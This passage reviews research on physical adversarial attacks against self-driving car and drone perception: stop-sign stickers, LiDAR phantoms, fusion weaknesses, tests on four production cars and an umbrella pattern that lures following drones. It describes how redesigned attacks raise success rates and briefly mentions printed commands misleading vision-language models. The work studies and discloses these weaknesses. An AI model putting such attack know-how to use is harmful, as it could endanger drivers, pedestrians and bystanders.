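In 2023, Wang and colleagues measured how well published attacks survive this processing, in what they describe as the first such study. They chose three methods of hiding a stop sign: RP2, the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues in a version for detectors; SIB, from 2019; and FTE, from 2022. They tested five pairings of these attacks with four detectors (YOLO v2, v3 and v5, and Faster R-CNN). They could not get source code for any of the attacks, so they rebuilt RP2 and FTE and printed SIB from images its inventors shared. Their copy of RP2 hid the sign in 61.0 per cent of frames within 30 feet, close to the 63.5 per cent in the original paper.

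The researchers measured the stickers' effect on a real road rather than relying on a simulator to draw them realistically. They stood the printed signs beside the road, filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4, and calculated how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then drove a virtual car towards a stop sign in SVL, a driving simulator, on a map of San Francisco in midday sun. As the car approached, the software randomly discarded the simulator's own detections at the miss rate measured on the road for that distance. The remaining detections went to a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The researchers tested speeds of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, with ten runs for each combination.

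The attacks hid the sign in about 45 per cent of frames on average, and the best attack hid it in 71 per cent. Yet the car never crossed the stop line, because the tracker always listed the sign before the car reached its braking distance. SIB, for example, hid the sign well from YOLO v3 at long range, but the detector still found it in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before a car at 30 miles per hour must brake.

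The 71 per cent figure also overstates the stickers' effect. It is an average over the nine distance bands for RP2 against YOLO v2. In the five furthest bands, from 20 to 45 metres, YOLO v2 missed the unaltered sign as well. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the stickered sign slightly more often than the plain one. The stickers reduced detection only within 10 metres, by which point a car at 25 miles per hour must already be braking hard.

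Wang and colleagues blamed two design choices. All three attacks average over views of the sign, and their inventors sampled its size in the image uniformly from a range. In a real approach, the sign appears small for more frames than it appears large. A sign of width *L* at distance *D* appears *s* = *fL*/*D* pixels wide, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. A camera approaching at constant speed *v* and taking *η* frames a second therefore records *ηfL*/(*vs*²) frames per pixel of size. It records four times as many frames around a width of 50 pixels as around 100, so uniform sampling gives too much weight to brief close-ups.

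The inventors had also chosen the range of sign sizes without considering braking. Hiding a sign achieves nothing when the car is too close to stop or when the detector could not see the sign anyway. A wide range also weakens the pattern. In one simulated comparison, a pattern optimised for signs between 30 and 416 pixels wide hid the sign in 98.6 per cent of frames at 4 to 5 metres, but in none at 10 to 15 metres.

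The team redesigned RP2 and FTE to sample sign sizes with realistic frequency, and only sizes seen at the distances that matter for stopping. They counted only combinations in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for the original attack, then for the redesigned one.

| Attack and detector | Speed (mph) | Frames hidden, all distances (%) | Frames hidden, critical distances (%) | Runs past the stop line (%) |
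|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 | 71 → 88 | 33 → 85 | 0 → 100 |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 | 53 → 70 | 34 → 66 | 0 → 40 |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 | 53 → 70 | 34 → 66 | 0 → 100 |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 | 41 → 62 | 27 → 57 | 0 → 10 |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 | 41 → 62 | 27 → 57 | 0 → 80 |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 | 41 → 62 | 27 → 57 | 0 → 100 |

The 10 per cent result needed a further adjustment to smooth the pattern. On average, the redesigned attacks caused a violation in about 70 per cent of runs. Realistic sizes alone gave 20 per cent, and the restricted range alone gave 28 per cent.

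The attack was more effective at higher speeds because a faster car must recognise the sign from further away, where it looks small and is easier to hide. However, the simulation used detection rates from the same videos at every speed, so it leaves out any extra blur from faster driving.

The finding that the original attacks caused no violations holds only for the team's first settings. They later ran FTE against YOLO v5 at 35 miles per hour with three different tracker settings. The original attack still failed every time when the car braked at 6 metres per second squared, but it caused violations in 20 to 50 per cent of runs when the car braked at 3.4. This is because the car needs about 20 metres to stop at the higher rate and 36 at the lower (*v*²/2*a*), and the original pattern works much better at 36 metres than at 20.

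The finding also does not extend to pedestrians. The team took a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a detector and pasted it digitally into their own videos to test it. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47 per cent of runs with the original pattern and 82 per cent with a redesigned one.

Ten runs per combination is a small sample, and discarding detections at random treats each frame as independent, although real misses cluster. Long streaks of misses help to delete an object from the tracker's list, while long streaks of detections help to add one, so it is unclear whether this simplification favours the attacker or the defender. The attacker also knew the detector's internals, and nobody drove a real car. Still, the experiment shows that a modest overall success rate can be enough if the successes come at the right distances. The redesigned FTE hid the sign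 from YOLO v5 in only 62 per cent of frames, less often than the original RP2 hid it from YOLO v2.

### A graph of how errors spread

Zhang and colleagues studied the same question by analysis. They selected 121 papers from a search covering 2015 to 2025 and mapped how the error from each attack would have to travel through a machine to affect its movement. In their graphs, a node is an attack (such as a patch), an error inside the system (such as a missed object) or a physical consequence (such as a collision). Each arrow between nodes has a condition that the error must meet to pass.

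To check the conditions, the researchers grade each error on precision (how exactly the attacker controls it), continuity (how reliably it lasts from frame to frame) and intensity (how far it exceeds ordinary faults). They also record how close the error is to the vehicle, and whether the vehicle and the false object are moving. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90 per cent of frames is graded medium at most for continuity, although a tracker can raise the grade to high by filling the gaps. A collision or a sudden stop requires an error close to a moving vehicle.

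Two experts drew each graph separately and then settled their differences. Fifteen specialists reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well. On every measure of correctness, at least 90 per cent rated the graphs correct or largely correct, but only 53 per cent approved of how they handled uncertainty. The grades are words rather than probabilities, so readers can use a graph to identify what would block an attack, but not to estimate how often the attack would succeed.

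Several obstacles to these attacks recur across the papers. In one study, sustaining a prediction error for six frames was much harder than causing it in a single frame. Errors about objects close to the car are hard to create because those objects fill more of the camera image and return more laser points. Some attacks also require information that a distant attacker is unlikely to have, such as the victim's LiDAR data, which one attack uses to calculate its forged GPS signals.

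Details of the driving software can also remove the weakness an attack depends on. Researchers have fooled Apollo's learned predictor, but Apollo uses it only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. Elsewhere, the lanes largely determine Apollo's predictions.

An error can also grow as it passes through the system. Object detection, prediction and planning all depend on the vehicle's estimate of its own position, so one false position can corrupt all three. Zhang and colleagues shifted this estimate by less than a metre in recorded driving data, and the software wrongly predicted that another car would accelerate towards the vehicle. In another test, they changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car and started a new track for the motorcycle, but this track had too little history for the software to predict the motorcycle's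 movement. The researchers inserted these errors directly into the data, so the tests show how an error spreads but not that a physical attack could cause it.

### Phantoms near and far

Zhang and colleagues use LiDAR spoofing to show how the conditions interact. The obvious attack places a phantom car directly in front of the vehicle so that the planner brakes hard. Cao and colleagues stopped Apollo this way in a replay. Zhang and colleagues consider such a phantom hard to create within 5 metres of a modern sensor, because an attacker cannot forge as many points as a real car returns at that distance. Newer LiDARs also vary the timing of their pulses or give them a signature to help reject forged echoes.

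A phantom at medium range needs less detail, but it is too far away to cause hard braking by itself, so the attacker makes it move. The tracker links its positions into a path, and the prediction module extends that path into the future.

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 13.4 metres a second (30 miles per hour), and a phantom car is 25 metres ahead in the next lane, 3.6 metres to the side. The phantom appears to move forwards at 5 metres a second while drifting towards the vehicle's lane at 1.2 metres a second. After three seconds, the vehicle would have travelled about 40 metres, and the phantom would be in its lane, 40 metres from the vehicle's starting point. The planner therefore predicts a collision and brakes while the phantom is still 25 metres ahead.

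This attack requires the phantom to persist and move smoothly over many frames. Zhang and colleagues believe existing spoofing equipment can achieve this, but they inferred it by combining results from separate papers, and it still needs a test on a vehicle.

The later steps have some experimental support. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), researchers altered the positions of vehicles in data that cars share with one another, then ran the victim car in a closed loop in the CARLA simulator. The car braked without cause on 9 of 12 roads, losing 52 per cent of its speed within a second on average. In another test, the false data showed a vehicle stopped in the victim's lane as being outside it, and the victim braked dangerously late in 4 of 10 cases. False positions can therefore affect prediction and planning and cause the car to brake wrongly. But the attack used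 a data link, so the result does not show whether a laser could create equally convincing positions.

Prediction software also tolerates many detection errors. In *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) shifted LiDAR points by less than 2 centimetres, which is within the sensors' normal inaccuracy. This changed the number of obstacles detected by up to 17.5 per cent. The prediction software withstood most of these changes, but some altered the predicted paths significantly. Such noise occurs without any attacker, so driving software must already tolerate much of it, and an attack has to produce an error that stands out from the noise.

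### Fusion as a defence and as a target

Sensor fusion stops an attack only if the combined result follows the unaffected sensor. In late fusion, the camera and LiDAR each produce a list of objects, and the software matches those that overlap. Early fusion combines the sensor data before detecting objects. Suppose the camera misses an object in 90 per cent of frames and the LiDAR misses it in 20 per cent, independently. A late-fusion system that accepts anything either sensor reports misses the object in 18 per cent of frames. If both sensors must agree, it misses the object in 92 per cent. Requiring agreement therefore gives worse protection against attacks that hide real objects, but better protection against those that create phantom ones.

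Few attack studies have tested fusion. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception. Forty-one interfered with a sensor's input, 7 with later processing and 6 with fusion, with some studies counted in more than one group. Sixteen proposed a defence that uses several sensors, but often did not test whether it would stop the attack they studied.

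An attacker can also target both sensors at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes 3D-printed objects whose shape misleads the camera and the LiDAR together, so that a car fails to detect the object and drives into it. It reports a success rate above 90 per cent across several types of object and several fusion algorithms. A single printed object is simpler to deploy than a sticker combined with a laser, but it is hard to design. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of LiDAR attacks, lists finding one object that deceives both sensors as a significant challenge. One difficulty is that the attacker must calculate how each change of shape would affect the camera image and the laser points, and some of the processing steps involved do not allow the usual gradient calculations.

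An attacker may need to deceive only one sensor if the fusion software relies mainly on that sensor. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that forges only LiDAR points but places them so that they dominate the combined result. Fusion software can also be vulnerable to delays in sensor data. When Zhang and colleagues delayed recorded LiDAR data by one second, a widely used camera-LiDAR detector missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

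Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, measured this dependence on one sensor. They corrupted either the camera images or the radar points in recorded driving data and left the other sensor's data intact. They tested two object detectors and three models that estimate distance, all of which combine data from both sensors. The mildest vertical motion blur cut the detectors' precision scores by 14 and 20 per cent, and the strongest cut both by 25 per cent. The mildest blur also raised the distance error by 37 to 251 per cent, depending on the model.

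Corrupting the radar did much less damage. Removing 70 per cent of its points lowered the detection scores by about 3 per cent and raised the distance error by 2 to 4 per cent. Even a 200 per cent error in the radar's distances lowered the detection scores by only 4 and 8 per cent. Zhou and colleagues explain that the detectors generally propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This filter removes false radar points, but it also means the radar can do little to restore an object the camera has missed.

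These models therefore resist attacks on the radar much better than attacks on the camera. The study does not show that fusion is useless against camera attacks, because it did not test camera-only models, which might have done worse. The blur was also general damage to the image, not a pattern designed to hide one object, and the experiment did not include a driving loop.

### What the simulations leave out

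A simulator's rendered images lack some of the imperfections of real cameras and printed patterns. Wang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using detection rates from filmed signs, but they had to simplify how errors follow one another. *MetAdv* (2025) uses a test platform that can pass a simulation's control commands to a physical vehicle. The test then includes real hardware, but it still depends on how faithfully the platform reproduces the scene.

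Many conclusions also depend on assumptions about sensor fusion. In the graphs by Zhang and colleagues, many paths to a collision have a condition such as "camera only" or "LiDAR dominates sensor fusion". Usually only the manufacturer knows whether a given car meets that condition.

Researchers mostly test Apollo, Autoware and OpenPilot because they can inspect and modify the code. A manufacturer may use a different detector, tracker or braking policy, which can greatly change the results. In the stop-sign experiments, changing only the braking rate turned an attack that never worked into one that worked up to half the time. Proofs about control loops have the same limitation, because the modelled system differs from the real one.

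End-to-end driving has received less attention, and Zhang and colleagues leave it out of their graphs. An end-to-end system may have no separate tracker to discard a brief error, so the failure of the original stop-sign attacks does not carry over to it. A learned model also made the decision for the simulated drone that Burbano and colleagues lured onto the wrong roof.

*AD²* tested attacks on two end-to-end driving agents in CARLA, including Poltergeist, which blurs the picture by disturbing the camera's stabiliser with sound. The agents' driving scores fell by up to 99 per cent. A very low score shows that the attack disrupted the journey, but not that it caused a crash. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.8 for running a stop sign. An agent that completes 80 per cent of its route and hits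 one pedestrian therefore scores 40, while one that stops after 1 per cent and hits nobody scores 1.

*Off the Rails* (2026) reports collisions directly. On one recorded drive, a patch raised the collision rate of two end-to-end planners from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent, and that of a third from 8.3 to 25.0 per cent. Two more collisions in a dozen trials would produce each of these increases, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect. Patches were also much less effective than direct changes to the image's pixels, with a collision rate of 13.6 per cent compared with 38.4 per cent.

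An attacker may want to steer a car to a chosen destination rather than crash it. *Beyond Crash* (2026) studies patches meant to do this to an end-to-end self-driving car while it appears to drive normally, and tests them in closed-loop simulation and on a small physical car. Measuring only the collision rate would miss such an attack, because the car could arrive at the wrong place without hitting anything.

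## Tests on products in use

Researchers who test a product don't have to guess which detector, tracker or memory rules the manufacturer chose, but they can rarely afford more than a few vehicles.

Tests on driver assistance go back to at least 2019, when Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, misled a Tesla's Autopilot with small stickers on the ground. Ismail (2026) notes in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that changed lane lines can sometimes make such a system veer off course. Sato and colleagues later designed patches for the road surface. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, these patches made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane within a driver's reaction time. In 2020, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected images of people and road signs, some for only a fraction of a second, and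 commercial driver-assistance systems reacted as if the people and signs were real.

Tests of printed signs were narrower. The team that developed FTE, the 2022 hiding attack later used in the simulated San Francisco drives, tested it on one car and did not name the model. Another team tested its fake signs on one Tesla. Both teams tried each attack only once.

### Four cars on a rooftop car park

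The five researchers who ran the San Francisco simulation, joined by Shaoyuan Xie, presented a much larger test at a security conference in February 2025. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars of model years 2023 and 2024, each from a different leading brand in the United States. They listed five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but did not say which four they used, and they number the cars 1 to 4.

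All four cars use a camera to recognise road signs and display them to the driver. Car 1 displays stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 display speed limits, and Car 2 displays both. The team therefore had five functions to attack, two for stop signs and three for 25 mph signs.

The researchers chose RP2, SIB and FTE because these were the only published hiding attacks using printed patterns that had already transferred from one model to another in physical tests. They left out their own redesigned attacks from 2023, which had not shown such transfer. They rebuilt the three chosen attacks with advice from the inventors. Their copies of RP2 and FTE came within about 3 percentage points of the published success rates, and their copy of SIB did better than the original.

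These were transfer attacks, so the team built the patterns on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks and two surrogates gave six patterns for each type of sign. The team tested these patterns on five functions, which made 30 combinations, and ran each combination three times.

The researchers set up the signs on the roof of a parking structure and drove towards them from about 50 metres away at 5 miles per hour, the site's speed limit. They ran all the tests on sunny days between 1 and 4 pm. No map could have listed the temporary signs, so a car that showed one on its display must have detected it.

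An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The car had to display a stop sign at some point before passing it. It had to display a speed limit as it passed the sign, because these cars show a new limit only once they are about halfway past.

Every car displayed every unaltered sign in all three runs. Of the 30 combinations, two succeeded every time and the other 28 never did, an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. The two that succeeded were RP2 built on Faster R-CNN and SIB built on YOLOv5, both against Car 2's stop-sign function.

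| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper (%) | Successful combinations, stop sign | Successful combinations, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| SIB | 46.1 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE | 89.8 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 |

The transfer rates in the original papers average 51.6 per cent, nearly eight times the rate on the cars. They also poorly predicted which attack would work. FTE failed on every car despite having the highest rate in the original papers. RP2 reliably defeated one car, although its original rate was the lowest.

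The gap is partly a matter of measurement, because the papers generally averaged success over single frames, while Wang and colleagues scored whole drives.

The 6.67 per cent figure is the chance of success for an attacker who picks one of these patterns and one of these functions at random, not for attackers in general. An attacker who can rent the same model as the victim's car can try all six patterns in an afternoon and keep whichever works. That attacker would have defeated one function out of five, and would have known in advance that the attack was reliable.

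Wang and colleagues estimate that the cars they tested represent at least 33.2 per cent of the vehicles with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is high because it counts all sales by the five brands on the list, including the one they did not test, and assumes that each tested model represents every car its brand sold.

Three runs are also too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally. A pattern that succeeded on half of all drives would still fail all three runs one time in eight, so some of the 28 failures could be attacks that sometimes work. The researchers think further runs would have changed little, because the detector gets many chances on every approach and the three runs of each test always gave the same result. Thirty runs of each test would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed completely in that time.

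The researchers do not know why Car 2's stop-sign function was more vulnerable than many research models. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the detector to avoid false alarms, which would make it more likely to reject a doubtful sign. They also suggest that the car may use an older model design, because new research takes a long time to reach production.

### Signs that stay in memory

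While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that some of the cars keep a detected sign in memory after it is gone. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where the sign had stood. Cars 2, 3 and 4 always responded as if the sign were still there, and Car 1 never did.

A typical research tracker would have dropped the sign within three seconds. These three cars instead store each sign with its location and drop it only after passing that location. This makes sense, since a stop sign still applies when a lorry hides it.

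Memory makes hiding a sign much harder, because a single detection anywhere on the approach is enough for the car to display the sign. It also makes faking a sign easier, since the fake needs to fool the detector only once.

Suppose the approach contains ten independent detection windows, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign. A pattern that hides a real sign in 90 per cent of windows must succeed in all ten, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. A fake sign that fools the detector in 10 per cent of windows needs to succeed only once, so it appears on the display with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. The fake sign is therefore nearly twice as likely to succeed over the whole approach, even though the hiding pattern is nine times better by the usual measure.

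If the windows always succeeded or failed together, the hiding pattern would work on 90 per cent of approaches and the fake sign on 10 per cent. In practice, the windows' results are probably only partly correlated.

Wang and colleagues turned the same reasoning into two formulas. Suppose a car can detect a sign from distance *d*, travels at speed *v* and needs time *t* to store a detection. The approach then contains *m* = *d*/(*vt*) windows. If *hⱼ* is the chance of hiding the sign in window *j*, and *aⱼ* is the chance that a fake sign fools the detector there, then

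chance of hiding the sign throughout = *h*₁ × *h*₂ × … × *hₘ*

chance of displaying the fake = 1 − (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × … × (1 − *aₘ*)

They prove that when the two kinds of attack have equal success rates in every window, the fake sign is always at least as likely to succeed as the hiding pattern. For example, with five windows and a 50 per cent success rate in each, the hiding pattern succeeds 3 per cent of the time and the fake sign 97 per cent.

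Under the formulas, a short range of distances at which an attack usually fails also sharply lowers its chance of hiding the sign for a whole approach. The researchers printed the three hiding attacks again and measured them outdoors at distances up to 30 metres, this time against the models the attacks were designed for. FTE hid the sign in 47.5 per cent of frames on average, but in only 3.1 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres. A car with memory would almost certainly store the sign in that range, so the estimated chance of hiding it for the whole approach was only 5.2 per cent. RP2 hid the sign in 56.8 per cent of frames, but in an estimated 6.6 per cent of approaches. SIB had no such range, and it hid the sign in 87.1 per cent of frames and an estimated 45.1 per cent of approaches.

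When the team used the patterns as transfer attacks on six other research models, the patterns hid the sign in 39.1 per cent of frames on average. Under the formula, that rate gives a 12.6 per cent chance of success over the approach, which is much closer to the result on the cars. The researchers conclude that memory may be a major reason why the attacks did so badly on the cars.

The researchers' own results suggest that this memory is not the main reason the attacks failed. Car 1 resisted all six stop-sign patterns without it, and Car 2, the only car they fooled, has it. Differences between the detectors must therefore matter at least as much.

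The slow speed of the test also gave the car's memory of signs an unusually large effect. If a car can detect a sign from 40 metres and needs one second to store it, an approach at 5 miles per hour contains about 18 one-second windows, while an approach at 30 miles per hour contains 3. A pattern with a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign in each window, independently of the others, would hide it throughout 15 per cent of the slow approaches and 73 per cent of the fast ones. The rooftop results may therefore understate how often hiding attacks would work on a road.

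Wang and colleagues used their formulas to compare the two versions of SIB, but did not try fake signs on the cars. Against a known model, the fake sign had an 87.6 per cent chance of success and the hiding pattern 45.1 per cent. As transfer attacks, the fake sign had a 64.2 per cent chance and the hiding pattern 12.4 per cent. The 97 per cent success rate that Ma and colleagues reported for fake signs on two production cars fits this prediction, though they also used a newer method to make their signs.

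Memory could also make more sophisticated fake signs less useful. SIB's inventors proposed nesting a small pattern for close range inside a larger one for long range. When Wang and colleagues added this design to RP2's fake sign, its average success per frame rose by about 22 per cent. The estimated chance of fooling a car with memory rose only from 98.2 to 100 per cent, because the simpler sign was already likely to succeed at least once.

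Nobody has yet worked out how a car's memory of earlier readings affects attacks that make it read one sign as another, such as a 25 mph limit as a 45. The effect depends on which reading the product keeps. If it keeps the first, the pattern has to work at long range, where the sign is small in the camera image. If later readings replace earlier ones, a speed limit pattern has to work just before the car passes the sign.

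These tests measured only what appeared on the car's display. A driver who watches the road can still see a stop sign that the car has missed, so the harm from a successful hiding attack depends on how much the driver relies on the display. Wang and colleagues note that some cars, including Teslas, can also respond to signs automatically, but they did not test this. Their results also come from transfer attacks in bright, dry conditions and do not cover rain, dusk or an attacker who has extracted a copy of the car's model.

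### Drones and the umbrella

Some consumer drones can follow a person by camera. The operator selects the person in one video frame, and a learned tracker draws a box around the best match in each new frame. The drone flies to keep the box centred in the picture and at its original size. If the box shrinks, the software treats the person as moving away, and the drone flies closer.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used a printed umbrella to draw in drones that follow a person by keeping the tracker's box at a constant size in the image. The person opens the umbrella towards the drone, and the pattern makes the tracker draw its box around a small part of the fabric. The drone then approaches until that part looks as large as the whole person did. If the original distance is *D*, the person's height is *H* and the boxed part is *h* high, the drone settles at a distance of *Dh*/*H*.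 For a person 1.8 metres tall and a boxed part 60 centimetres high, a drone that started 12 metres away would stop at 4 metres.

An attacker can bring the drone within reach only if the boxed part keeps shrinking as the drone approaches. Xie and colleagues therefore designed nested patterns, in which a camera picks out smaller shapes at closer range. They first tested the patterns on trackers whose internals they knew, using a drone they had built. For safety, instead of flying the drone, one of them carried it forward until the box regained its original size. With nested patterns the drone always ended up within half a metre of the umbrella, while patterns without nesting stopped it further away.

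They then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without knowing how the drones' trackers worked. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres from its target. It came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never close enough to crash. In a separate demonstration, the researchers caught one with a net. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 are lighter and follow at about 2 metres. The Neo came within half a metre, close enough to crash into the umbrella, in six flights, and the X1 did so in eight.

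Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's check on the tracker's state. The success rates are imprecise because they are based on only ten flights per drone. Six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26 to 88 per cent.

Even so, the drone tests are stronger evidence about products than the sign tests. The umbrella pattern changed how all three drones moved, while the sign patterns worked on only one car of four and changed what it displayed. The control loop also helps the attacker here, because each metre the drone moves forward gives its camera a larger and sharper view of the umbrella.

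Only one of the umbrellas fooled the commercial drones, and its pattern looks like a small standing person. On four research trackers, a plain photograph of the target printed on the umbrella scored 36.0 per cent on average, compared with 33.9 per cent for patterns without nesting. The successful umbrella may therefore have worked largely as a decoy, with the search for a pattern adding little. A drone that estimates distance from apparent size alone will get it wrong whenever its tracker follows a smaller copy of the target, and changing the neural network would not fix this.

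The photograph, however, depends on the right person and background. With an unfamiliar person in an unfamiliar place, its score fell to 12.6 per cent, while the nested patterns scored 34.0 per cent. The nested patterns transferred poorly between research trackers, averaging 4.0 per cent compared with 13.1 per cent for patterns without nesting. An attacker who doesn't know the drone's software must therefore give up some of the pull that makes nested patterns effective.

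The attack also requires the person being followed to notice the drone and point the umbrella at it, usually from within 20 metres. That person might be avoiding the police or defending themselves against a stalker, so the attacker is not always the one causing harm.

### Robotaxis and borrowed cameras

Few published tests involve robotaxis. Researchers can rent a family car, but they need the operator's cooperation to take a robotaxi onto a closed road. The closest substitutes are research vehicles. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers used mirrors to redirect a LiDAR's laser pulses, to create false obstacles or hide real ones. They tested the mirrors outdoors on a vehicle running Autoware, first with a safety driver at the wheel and then with the software in control, and reported detection errors that led to unsafe planning and control.

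In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), another team attacked software that builds a map as the car drives. They used a flashlight, among other methods, against a test vehicle on closed roads in an industrial park, while a colleague held a remote emergency brake. Both experiments used a whole vehicle, which makes them more realistic than a simulation, but neither vehicle was a commercial robotaxi.

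The sign attack by Burbano and colleagues, which uses printed words as commands, is even further from current products. Ismail writes that it does not necessarily threaten existing self-driving cars yet. He also argues that a car that misses an obscured stop sign would still sense cross traffic and brake. This is plausible for a car with good all-round sensors, but he cites no test of it.

Some studies use a product's camera with a different detector. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the flashing lights of emergency vehicles interfere with detection, using footage from a Tesla Model 3, a car from an unnamed manufacturer and five add-on driver-assistance cameras. In one test, the Tesla's front camera filmed a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds, with emergency lights flashing for the last 15. With the lights off, four open-source detectors recognised the car with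 more than 90 per cent confidence. With the lights on, the confidence of three of them repeatedly fell below 40 per cent, and in one frame it fell to 3 per cent.

Feldman and colleagues note that an attacker could cause the same problem with lights bought online. They had no access to Tesla's detector, so they warn that their findings may differ from what happens inside a Tesla. The footage shows that glare reaches Tesla's camera, but how Tesla's software handles it is unknown.

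Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* reports that in August 2026 the security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a Toyota in a patterned vinyl wrap past a Flock roadside camera, which recorded the car but apparently did not classify it as a car. This was a single demonstration, and Flock cameras identify vehicles but do not control them.

### Replies from manufacturers

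Wang and colleagues informed the makers of all four cars and agreed with them not to identify the models. This protects the companies and makes the attack harder to copy. But an owner of one of the five listed models cannot tell whether theirs is the one with the vulnerable stop-sign function, and other researchers would have to test up to five cars to learn whether a software update has fixed the vulnerability. The paper does not report a fix.

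Xie and colleagues informed both drone manufacturers before publishing, and their university, UC Irvine, announced the disclosure. The paper includes no response from either company.

Feldman and colleagues received replies about the emergency lights from Tesla and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Tesla thanked them but wrote that "adversarial modifications to the environment are outside the scope of our bug bounty program", which rewards people who report security flaws. The reply leaves open whether Tesla's detector has the problem, but it suggests that researchers cannot expect a reward for reporting a physical attack on a Tesla. NHTSA replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights in some circumstances, so the regulator has confirmed a fault in products, though not an attack.

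Disclosing an attack to a company does not by itself show that the company's product is vulnerable. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tested only open-source models and data, but the researchers informed Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi because those companies' systems resemble the system assumed in the paper.

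## Incident records and the motives of attackers

Researchers or security specialists carried out all of the product tests described so far. The fourth premise of the risk argument is that someone who intends harm will also attempt an attack. There is no known, confirmed case of a physical adversarial attack on the perception model of a car, drone, aircraft or robot causing harm outside research. How much this absence means depends on whether such an attack would appear in public records.

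### Incident databases, crash reports and news

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compares research on attacks with what real attackers do. Gradients are the calculations that guide most of the pattern searches described earlier. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm and near misses involving AI systems. In slides from February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues report that they looked there and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They answer the question "Do real attackers compute gradients?" with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

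The database contains reports about altered stop signs, but not every report is evidence of an attack. For example, IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) is a news article about Eykholt and colleagues' laboratory stickers.

The database's page for *Autonomous vehicle systems* lists only other kinds of incidents. In February 2024, a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco hit a cyclist hidden behind a truck. In April 2025, a delivery vehicle in the Chinese city of Xianyang dragged a fallen scooter whose shape it had not fully recognised. In September 2024, two men stopped a Waymo car by blocking its path and demanded the passenger's contact details. The men acted deliberately, but the car correctly detected people in front of it.

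MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It grades a technique "Realized" if a real attacker has used it, and "Demonstrated" if it has worked only in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system. In the July 2026 edition, "Physical Countermeasures" is graded "Demonstrated", although the entry covers disguises, decoys and laser pointers as well as printed patterns. MITRE grades the evasion of AI models in general as "Realized", so the catalogue does include real attacks of other types. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data, lists one case under the physical entry, a 2020 case in which MITRE's own testers fooled a commercial face identification service.

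Crash reports are a weaker source for this question. Khan, Islam and Hasan cite a count of 617 autonomous vehicle crashes reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and May 2024. Companies file these reports only after a crash, so the data would miss an attack that made a car run a stop sign at an empty junction. If an attack caused a crash, the company might record it as an ordinary perception failure unless someone went back to examine the sign.

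Press coverage of printed commands in 2026 also describes demonstrations. Ismail asked people in the industry about the signs that Burbano and colleagues used to mislead vision-language models. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, replied that such an attack would matter only to a car that relied solely on one model of this type for sensing and control. A source at a self-driving company told him that no production car yet does so. Mobileye has a commercial interest in its answer, but the answer is consistent with the absence of reported attacks.

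### Cases that come close

In the nearest case on the road, a content creator named Jason Carr wore a shirt with a stop sign on it and Waymo cars stopped for him, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an AI-generated summary of the incident. This was an appearing attack on a commercial robotaxi, but Carr needed no computer search for a pattern, and the summary records no actual harm. The shirt did show a stop sign, so the car's mistake was to treat it as a traffic signal. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) had already listed pedestrians in such shirts among the ordinary situations a self-driving car must handle.

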